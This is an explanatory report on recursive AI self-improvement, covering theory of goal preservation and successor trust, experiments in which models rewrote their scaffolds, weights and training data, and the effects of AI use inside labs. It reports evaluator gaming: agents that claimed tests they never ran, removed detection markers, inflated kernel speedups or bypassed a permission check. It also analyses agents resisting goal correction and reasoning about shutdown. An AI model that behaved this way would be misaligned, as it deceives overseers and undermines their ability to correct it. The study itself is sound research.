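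A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses either a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it presses red in the other round with probability *q*, then pressing red is worth 5*q* dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*). It therefore presses red whenever *q* is above two thirds, and because two greens would pay twice as much as two reds, it has a good reason to rewrite itself.

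Demski and colleagues' first theorem for agents of this type rules out these traps by assumption, and they call the agent's resulting faith in its own decisions "bold and unjustifiable". A later version instead requires the agent to know what its future self will choose. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that extends their proof, any error in this knowledge carries over to the conclusion without growing. If the agent can be wrong by up to five points of utility, it might still prefer a self-modification that seems up to five points better. The agent could trust itself fully in the long run only if learning reduced the error to zero.

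The Löbian obstacle is weak evidence that a superintelligent AI couldn't redesign itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, described it as unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Language models don't, and human engineers routinely release new systems without proving much about them.

But giving up proof means accepting some risk with every redesign, and the risks add up. If each redesign has an independent 99 percent chance of preserving an AI's goals, the chance that they survive 100 redesigns is only 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance, each redesign would need a 99.99 percent chance of preserving them. Testing rarely gives that much assurance. A thousand tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar situations, and a successor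 might behave differently once the tests are over.

### Trusting a successor one can't predict

Like the dam AI, any AI that builds a more capable successor has to reason about actions it can't predict in detail. If it could predict them, it would already be as capable as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincing characters much more intelligent than himself. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a successor under this limitation.

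People already trust reasoning whose results they can't predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't have predicted its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and this justified their belief that it would try to win. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* applies the idea to a single mind. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what the new thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning.

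Standard expected-utility theory is little help here because it describes an ideal agent that has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, including what its successor would do. Researchers therefore turned to formal proofs as a model of abstract reasoning, which led them to Löb's theorem.

Deep Blue was an unusually easy case because its programmers had written its search procedure and chess has an undisputed definition of winning. An AI that trains a successor may not be able to interpret the successor's weights, and its goals might not have such a clear definition of success. It could probably trust a successor to design faster chips sooner than it could trust one to run a country on its behalf.

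### A threshold for introspection

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that a system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own operation and target its changes accordingly. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below some level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues conjecture a similar *introspection threshold* for AI, below which errors accumulate and progress stalls, and above which each round of changes can bring real gains.

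They prove part of this for an idealised program that contains a complete description of itself. Such a program can turn into any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. It can even replace the part that makes the modifications. It stores the new version as inactive data, transfers control to it, and then overwrites the old version. They also prove a converse, that a self-contained program needs a description of itself to be able to change itself completely and in a directed way.

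These theorems are mostly about which designs a program can reach. A program can reach every possible design by stepping through them all in order of length, and one of the constructions in the paper does this for part of the code. If that part is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. A competent program would find the good ones without trying the rest, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by judging each change on a limited number of simulated steps, so a fault that appears only later goes unnoticed.

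They think the evidence does not show that any current language model has crossed the threshold. No one has established that the models can access their complete weights, and the models' reports about their own states may just repeat patterns from their training text. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make the related claim in *Position* that an agent can improve itself effectively only if it evaluates and adapts its own learning processes.

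If the threshold exists, it probably matters less for an AI that builds successors than for one that edits itself. The necessity theorem covers only self-contained programs, and as Armstrong argued, a model can train a better model without understanding its own weights.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Even if an AI could check a redesigned version of itself, it might not want to become that version. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system with goals will try to keep them. For example, an AI that loves books would refuse a change that made it enjoy burning them, because it can foresee that its future self would destroy books, which is a terrible outcome by its present standard.

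In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates. Their model lets an agent change its utility function, or its rule for choosing actions, in any way and at any time. They gave the agent more access than a real system would have, to see whether it would use that access.

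Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose, for illustration, that it earns an average of 0.6 per move while it plays properly, that it would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring about the game, and that each move counts 90 percent as much as the one before. Counted from the first move after the change, a constant reward is then worth ten times its size in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). Three kinds of agent would reach different decisions.

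| Agent | How it values the future | Value of new goal | Value of old goal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by whatever goal it will have then | 10 | 6 | changes its goal |
| Ignorant | by its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 | has no preference |
| Realistic | by its present goal, allowing for the change in its play | 1 | 6 | keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent gives itself a perfect score and may then act only to survive and keep that score, which could make the agent hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't take into account that modifying itself will affect its later decisions, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal rule for choosing actions, it will modify itself only in ways that leave its actions just as good by its original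 utility function. It can still make itself faster, for example.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but the Vingean principle makes this doubtful for large changes. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Researchers have seen this kind of cheating in real self-improving agents.

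Realistic agents can best be trusted not to spoil their own goals, but they are also the most likely to oppose people who want to repair those goals. If the original utility function contains a mistake, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

It isn't clear which of these agents an advanced language model would resemble. Current models don't explicitly calculate the expected utility of their future selves' actions, and their goals may not be stable enough for the question to have a definite answer.

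### Why an AI might refuse to build a successor

Omohundro's argument supports self-improvement as long as the AI can keep its goals while it becomes more capable. If it can't be sure of that, the same argument counts against self-improvement. The economist Joshua Gans made this point in *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018). He considered an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could make more of them by gaining power over people. To do so, it would have to create another AI that specialises in acquiring power, and the new AI would then have power over its maker. Gans argued that if people can't control a superintelligent AI, a superintelligent AI would have just as much trouble controlling another one.

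The legal scholar Peter Salib generalises the argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He thinks an improved AI would threaten the original in much the same way a superhuman AI would threaten people. An AI capable of AI research would probably understand this danger and, unless it had solved its own alignment problem, would have a good reason not to improve itself. Editing the existing system in place doesn't avoid the problem. If the edited system pursues different goals, it has stopped pursuing the original ones, whether or not anyone considers it the same AI.

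How much confidence would the AI need? Let *a* be its chance of achieving its goals without a stronger successor, and *b* its chance with one that shares them. Assume that a successor with other goals would reduce its chance to zero. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares its goals, building one is worthwhile when

*pb* > *a*

If *b* is 0.9, the AI has to be at least 89 percent sure that the successor will share its goals when *a* is 0.8, and at least 56 percent sure when *a* is 0.5. If its developer is about to replace it, so that *a* is only 0.05, it should go ahead even if it is just 6 percent sure. Gans and Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI with good prospects as it is, and hardly applies when those prospects are poor.

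Assigning zero value to a failed successor also exaggerates the danger in some cases, because a successor that wanted slightly different paperclips might still be worth building.

### Rivals and orders

Other AIs can make refusing to build a successor a bad strategy. Suppose ten AIs can each build a stronger successor, and each has an independent 10 percent chance per year of doing so despite the risk. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An AI that expects this can no longer count on keeping its position by staying as it is, so the *a* in its calculation falls. Even AIs that would all prefer to stop could end up racing to build successors. They might be able to prevent this by inspecting one another's code, which people can't do with one another's brains, and agreeing on limits, but the agreement would have to include every AI capable of breaking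 it.

Developers have their own reasons to build successors. An AI that would never choose to train a stronger model may still do so because its developer tells it to. Its reluctance affects the outcome only if it can refuse, or can do the work badly without anyone noticing.

Some AIs might not mind the risk that a redesign would change their goals. The hedonistic chess agent is not attached to its present goal. An AI whose aims shift with each new prompt has few lasting aims to protect, and another might value intelligence for its own sake and welcome a smarter replacement. People also differ in how much they would mind a change in their values, and there is no strong reason to expect all AIs to be like Omohundro's.

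### An easier alignment problem, and safer upgrades

An AI's alignment problem might also be easier than ours. Human values are hard to write down, and human brains work very differently from neural networks. An AI could start its successor from a copy of its own weights, train it with a similar method and compare the two on millions of questions. It would still have to detect any difference that appears only once the successor is much more capable, but it would start much closer to its target than people do.

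A superintelligent AI, as defined here, would also be far better than human researchers at solving alignment problems, so Gans and Salib's argument is more convincing for an AI near the human level. It still applies to some degree at higher levels, because each generation would again have to control something more capable than itself. But it is more relevant to whether AIs would willingly turn themselves into superintelligences than to what a superintelligence would do later.

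A cautious AI could choose upgrades that don't alter what it wants, such as faster code, more chips, or better tools. Schmidhuber expected the Gödel machine to make similarly selective changes, since it is often easier to prove that a limited rewrite is useful than that a total one is. Replacing the weights or the learning method is riskier, because both help determine the resulting system's goals. Running more copies carries an intermediate risk, because the copies start with the same goals but could come to disagree as they learn different things.

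A selective AI of this kind would improve only part of its design, even if it had the access and skill to change everything. If it refused to change parts that accounted for 20 percent of its resource use, and could not design around them, by Amdahl's law it could become at most five times as efficient. That is still a large gain, and an AI that began with superhuman abilities might not need that much.

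### The gap between "can" and "would"

The premise that a superintelligent AI could improve every part of its own design means the least when applied to its goals, because changing a goal is unlike finding a better chip design. A realistic agent judges any change to its final goals by the goals it already has, so almost no change could count as an improvement. A hedonistic agent can "improve" its goals in one step by replacing them with something that is always satisfied.

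As an exception, an AI might benefit from changing its goals when other agents respond to what it wants. Demski and colleagues note that some agents can't credibly threaten to punish a broken contract, because carrying out the threat after the breach would only leave them worse off. Such an agent might benefit from changing itself into one that always carries out its threats. It would still be adopting the new goal because doing so serves its original one.

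For most other components, an outside observer may be unable to tell whether an AI can't improve them or won't. An AI that can't improve its learning method and one that won't risk changing it both leave it alone, and their progress slows in the same way. But a shortage of chip factories takes years to overcome, while an AI's reasons for restraint could disappear in a day if it found a reliable way to check its successors or learned that its developer was about to shut it down. An AI's past restraint is therefore poor evidence of how much of itself it could change.

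## Experiments in which AI systems modified parts of themselves

Researchers have let AI systems rewrite their own scaffolds, edit their own weights, write their own training data and redesign the algorithms that train other models. Most of these experiments let the system change one component and kept the rest fixed. The systems were far below superintelligence, so their failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Their successes are stronger evidence, since a superintelligence could presumably do at least as well.

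A system that keeps any change that raises its score on one set of tasks may end up good only at those tasks. The most useful experiments therefore also test the changed system on tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

### Scaffolds

The scaffold is the easiest component to experiment on because it is ordinary code that a language model can read, rewrite and test within hours.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, a coding agent rewrites its own code while the language model inside it stays fixed. Tests replace the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on building agents, the system keeps an archive of agents and selects a parent for each round by its performance and number of descendants. The parent writes a modified version of itself, which the system then runs on a set of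 coding tests. Working versions stay in the archive even if they score below the best one, because a later improvement may build on them.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that compares several attempts at a solution. These changes still helped when the researchers put a different language model inside the agent.

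Testing every candidate takes a lot of compute. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could choose its changes without task scores. In their system, ELITE, the language model proposes several improvements to an agent and implements each one separately. It then reads the resulting programs, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm only that the program runs and has the required parts.

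On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent, a difference of less than one task, but took 8.8 times as long. Without further changes, the ELITE agent solved 73.3 percent of tasks on another version of SWE-bench and 69.3 percent on Polyglot. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, performance collapsed. So a model can apparently judge changes to a scaffold quite well by reading them, as long as automatic checks catch the broken programs.

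The best evidence that such gains carry over comes from AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if its solutions score better on hidden data.

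During eight days without human intervention, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one divided its attempts among five strategies. The final agent also stopped copying its whole history into every prompt, which made typical prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

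Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any of the selection tasks. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four.

A self-written scaffold may also score higher just because it uses more computing power on each task. *Dalek* cites an experiment that gave evolved scaffolds and simpler methods the same feedback and computing budgets. The evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat simply using more computation on each answer, and their gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. This objection applies less to AIDE², which gave every version of the agent the same budget.

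### Weights

Training normally changes a model's weights by gradient descent, a procedure that moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces errors. SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, keeps this procedure but lets the model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes notes about what follows from it, and trains on the notes. When it later answered questions without seeing the passages, it got 47.0 percent right, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passages alone. But SEAL discards the new weights after each episode, as Zhang and Li point out in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), so what the model learns from one passage doesn't help with the next.

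In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a language model edit its own weights without gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems. It could write code to change the weights, run the edited model and compare the results, but the software blocked any form of training.

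In one session, the model found that 80.5 percent of its answers had hit the length limit, while 96 percent of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a consistent difference. It first tried weakening this pattern in the late layers, which made its answers worse. It then reduced the pattern by 5 percent in an early layer, which raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

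Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved practice problems before each submission. In eight sessions with this check, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew without submitting one in the other five. The best edit added 0.5 to a single setting in every layer of one type and raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points.

The gain probably comes largely from helping the model stop. On one problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of room. Fixing this fault is useful, but a smaller achievement than learning to solve harder problems. Each session also started from the original weights, so later edits replaced earlier ones instead of building on them.

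Smaller models from the same family had the same access and did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and broke themselves. The 9-billion model's accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5 percent to zero after its edit.

In another test, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The undamaged model examined the copy and found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical one in its matrix. It capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, and accuracy recovered to 33 percent. Capping them only in the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55 percent. The model had tested its repair only on text, but the repair also raised the copy's score on image tasks from 7.3 to 70.2 percent.

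These results weaken the objection that a neural network is too opaque for an AI to find a flaw in its own weights. But the damage was unusually easy to spot, and an undamaged model's limitations may not come from a few extreme values.

### Training data

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, starts with two copies of one language model. The first copy writes mathematics problems and earns the most reward for problems that the second solves about half the time. The second copy trains on these problems and treats its own most common answer as correct. The two copies take turns, so the problems get harder as the second copy improves. People supply no problems or answers, but they choose the training method and the rewards.

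A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. It also gained about 7.5 points on tests of general reasoning, although it had practised only mathematics.

The method's weakness is that it grades the solver against the solver's own most common answers. Over three rounds, the share of those answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent because the problems had become harder. A model that trains on its own mistakes may eventually stop improving. This problem is less serious where a program can check the answers, as in much of coding.

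### Learning methods and infrastructure

AlphaEvolve, which found the unnecessary bits in Google's chip circuit, works on any program that can be scored automatically. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and an evolutionary search keeps the better programs. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, so Gemini models helped speed up the training of their own future versions.

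The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve would have to find many such improvements to change the pace of AI development much. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this type of work, in which agents try to speed up training and inference software without reducing the quality of its output.

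A better learning method could matter more, because every later training run would benefit. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can design one. Each agent had four hours and one graphics chip to improve the training algorithm in a research project. The researchers then ran its code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent couldn't access. The experiment tested a skill that self-improvement requires, but it wasn't self-improvement, because the agents worked on other, mostly small models.

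Six AI systems, tested at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts at ten tasks. On a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result, the average score was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. Some perfect results are unattainable, such as predicting every word of a text with certainty, so the low averages understate how well the systems did. But 124 attempts scored below the original algorithm, some only slightly.

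Of the changes that Chi and colleagues could classify, fewer than half altered how the model learns. The rest adjusted settings such as the length of training or the learning rate. Changes to how the model learns scored 0.226 on average and the others 0.126, though stronger systems were also more likely to attempt the first kind. At the lowest level of reasoning effort, 8 percent of submissions changed how the model learns, compared with 64 percent at the highest.

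Some of the best results don't generalise far. In one game, agents got perfect scores by replacing trial-and-error learning with imitating the best moves, which a program had calculated. This is a sensible method, but it works only where someone can already calculate the right answer.

### The evidence for each component

| Component | Experiment | What people fixed | Gain | Results beyond the tasks used for selection |
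|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model, tests | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Changes also helped other language models |
| Scaffold | ELITE, Ren and colleagues | Language model, method of combining changes | 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro | 73.3% and 69.3% on two other benchmarks |
| Scaffold | AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues | Language models, budget, rewriting agent | 0.703 to 0.778 | Matched or beat the engineers' agent on four new benchmarks |
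| Weights | SEAL | Training procedure | 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about passages | New weights discarded after each episode |
| Weights | Self-rewriting, Fan and colleagues | Scaffold, practice problems | 6.6 points | Gain measured on new mathematics problems |
| Weights | Five rounds of edits, Zhang and Li | Scaffold, selection problems | 2.5 points | 1.45 points on new mathematics problems |
| Training data | R-Zero | Training method, rewards | About 6.5 points in mathematics | About 7.5 points in general reasoning |
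| Learning method | AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues | Evaluator, time, hardware | Average of 0.166, against 0.1 for the original | Hidden final test of the same task |
| Training software | AlphaEvolve | Language models, evaluator | Kernel 23% faster | Gemini's training 1% shorter |

AI has also changed parts of chip designs, as described earlier. Evaluators are almost absent from the table because researchers usually keep them fixed so they can measure progress. Ren and colleagues mention an exception called RQGM, which revises its evaluation criteria as it searches. None of the experiments in the table set out to let a system choose new goals, and none let one system change every component at once.

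### Did the systems get better at improving themselves?

An AI can get better at coding or mathematics without getting better at improving itself. To tell these apart, researchers can have the old and new versions each try to improve the same system on the same budget. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends controls of this kind, including one that keeps the original improver while the rest of the system develops and another that removes what the improver learned from earlier repairs.

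SEAL passes a modest version of this test. Training on its own notes brought the model to 39.7 percent before the researchers rewarded it for writing useful notes, and to 47.0 percent afterwards. The model got better at producing its own training material, but only because people had set up a reward for doing so.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also offers some evidence that an agent's changes to itself can help it make further improvements. When its developers had the original agent do all the rewriting, progress levelled off sooner. This makes sense, since rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task. But a full run cost about $22,000, so the comparison includes very few runs.

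The eight-day AIDE² run didn't test whether the improved agent was better at improving agents, because the engineers' own agent did all the rewriting, using a stronger language model than the agents it rewrote. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test". They let the agent from step 47 do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps, and the engineers' agent in three others. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs with the self-improved agent got close to their final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others, but the results varied too much to draw conclusions from three runs each.

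Zhang and Li let each improved model write the next change. In each round, a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrote eight candidate edits to its own weights. They merged the edit that scored best on 500 hidden problems into the model, which then started the next round. The model answered each problem four times, so the gains amount to a small number of answers.

| Round | Gain in accuracy (points) | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
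|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

These results do not look like acceleration. The edited models may still have been better editors than the original, but the first round could have used up the easiest gains and hidden the improvement. A comparison in which the original model wrote all the edits would have helped to separate these effects, but Zhang and Li report no such comparison.

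*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated robot. The robot's AI could rewrite both the instructions it reads and its method for revising them. After each of five separate improvement runs, the robot succeeded in 18 to 42 more of 99 new episodes than at the start. The system adopted one change to its revision method, but the experiment couldn't establish that the new method was better.

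Whether a loop improves itself at all seems to depend on the underlying model. *Dalek* describes STOP, an earlier program that improves other programs and then receives its own code as input. Its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Fan and colleagues' smaller models also failed. These results are a reason not to extrapolate from today's weak loops to a superintelligence, but they don't show how much further the gains would grow with capability.

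Consistent with these experiments, Wu and colleagues conclude in a September 2026 survey that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. They add that existing studies do not establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap from November, finds the same gap in AI research agents, which have no comprehensive mechanism for turning progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability.

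Another roadmap, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, came out in September and proposes five levels of self-improvement. Its authors work at leading Chinese universities and technology companies, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people still lead most of the development at the lower levels. At the top level, the AI improves the improvement process itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

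Even if a system clearly got better at improving itself, its progress would not necessarily speed up, because the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than its skill at finding them.

### When a system can game its evaluator

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko gave its rules credit for useful discoveries. In 1983 Lenat reported that one rule had quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their creators.

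Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of its agents claimed to have run tests they had never run. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and measured its progress with a function that checked the agents' logs for special markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, so the function could no longer detect the false claims.

Self-improvement makes such behaviour more serious because later versions can inherit it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes a hypothetical coding agent that gets around a permission check, earns a high score, and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The evaluator can also deteriorate if a system revises it using outputs that the evaluator previously favoured, because each revision may reinforce the same blind spots.

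Self-improvement doesn't always make gaming more common. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up kernels, a task the agents had not done during the eight-day run, and then put the kernels into real training programs to see whether the speedups held there. The original agent gamed the speed measurement in 55 percent of 38 cases, the final agent in 32 percent, and the engineers' agent in 39 percent.

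A plausible reason is that AIDE² chose its rewrites by scores that the research agent couldn't see while it worked, so an agent gained nothing by looking good only on the visible score. However, Srikanth and colleagues did not determine which rewrites caused the decline, and 38 cases is a small sample.

One rewrite also repaired a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. This helped, but an agent that can repair the script that scores it might also be able to corrupt it.

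Even when the evaluator is hidden, scores can be inflated without any model cheating. Zhang and Li used the same 500 hidden problems in every round to choose the best of eight edits, which favours edits that happen to suit those problems. The total gain was 2.5 points on those problems, but only 1.45 points on 500 others.

These precautions leave a gap in the evidence for the premise. Researchers can trust a measured gain most when the system can't access the evaluator, but a system that could change every component would have that access. An experiment that withholds it can't show how well the system would use that access.

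### The cost of checking changes

A system that doesn't prove that its changes are beneficial has to test them. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) this testing uses. They gave agents a series of software and computer-terminal tasks and let them improve their scaffolds or skills along the way, while the language models' weights stayed fixed.

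In the three most elaborate methods, checking took between 74.8 and 93.6 percent of the tokens used for self-improvement. In total, self-improvement used more tokens than the tasks did. In one series of 89 tasks, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its existing skills and 182 million to do the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a very simple one, in which the agent revised a short note about its recent failures after every four tasks, without testing whether the new note helped. The simple method matched or exceeded the accuracy of all three elaborate methods in every setting and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average.

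The comparison puts the elaborate methods at a disadvantage because each series had at most 105 tasks. An improvement that takes many tokens to develop can still save tokens overall if the agent uses it often enough. In one series, a method called Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement and then about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note. At that rate, and with no further tokens used on improvement, the savings would offset the initial 578 million after about 1,700 tasks, a number that a widely used coding agent would reach quickly.

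Expensive checks limit how much a smarter AI could speed up the loop. If checking accounts for 93.6 percent of the cost, an AI that came up with changes for free would lower the total cost by a factor of only 1.07. At 74.8 percent, the factor is 1.34. To do much better, the AI would have to get by with fewer or cheaper checks, for instance by getting more changes right the first time. ELITE shows that this is possible for scaffolds, where a model can predict a good deal from reading the code.

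Changes to components other than scaffolds take longer to test. In AI4AI-Bench, testing a new learning method took up to 12 hours, even on small models, and testing a new chip takes months. This is probably one reason why so many of the experiments concern scaffolds. The shortage of evidence about other components is therefore due to slow testing as well as the limits of the AI systems.

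## How far AI already speeds up its own development

AI companies now use their own models throughout the development of the next ones. Models write most of the code at Anthropic, run experiments and check one another's work, while people decide what to work on and step in where the models fail. If the "self" is a whole laboratory, this is already partial self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily measure it because the companies hold most of the evidence.

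### More code per engineer

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

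Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But the company had not thought the problem worth that much time, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

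Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs won't speed up nearly as much. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

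In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

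In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two leading laboratories disclosed within a week in September 2026 that AI was doing more and more of the work on its next version.

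OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) read from one of the company's charts that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of tokens a day in mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. At that rate, the figure would pass $200,000 a day in about six months. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI only a tenth of their list price, as dprkay supposes, growth like this can't last long unless the models become much cheaper to run.

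### From code to research

When researchers produce eight times as much code, their research output rises by a smaller factor. Kwa estimated that factor by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up the rest of their work. In a formula of the same type as Greenblatt's for labour and compute, these assumptions imply that research output per person rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

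The estimated gain in researchers' productivity depends little on how well code can replace other research work. Across the range that Kwa considers reasonable, researchers end up between 2.75 and 2.9 times as productive. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code is possible only if AI has made coding much more than eight times as fast. This shift gives them much more time for other work. If code replaces other work well, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to produce eight times as much code.

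The calculation also rules out the most extreme bottleneck, in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code that researchers had reason to write, but they wrote eight times as much.

Researchers who use AI may be writing code they don't need, or using more lines for the same purpose. In a 2025 trial by METR, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. If the central value of 1.8 applies, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and researchers are only 2.1 times as productive. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times.

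By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same. This is roughly consistent with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic also said that the gains were mostly in engineering.

Surveys have produced higher numbers. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, pointed out that if this were literally true, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered this very unlikely.

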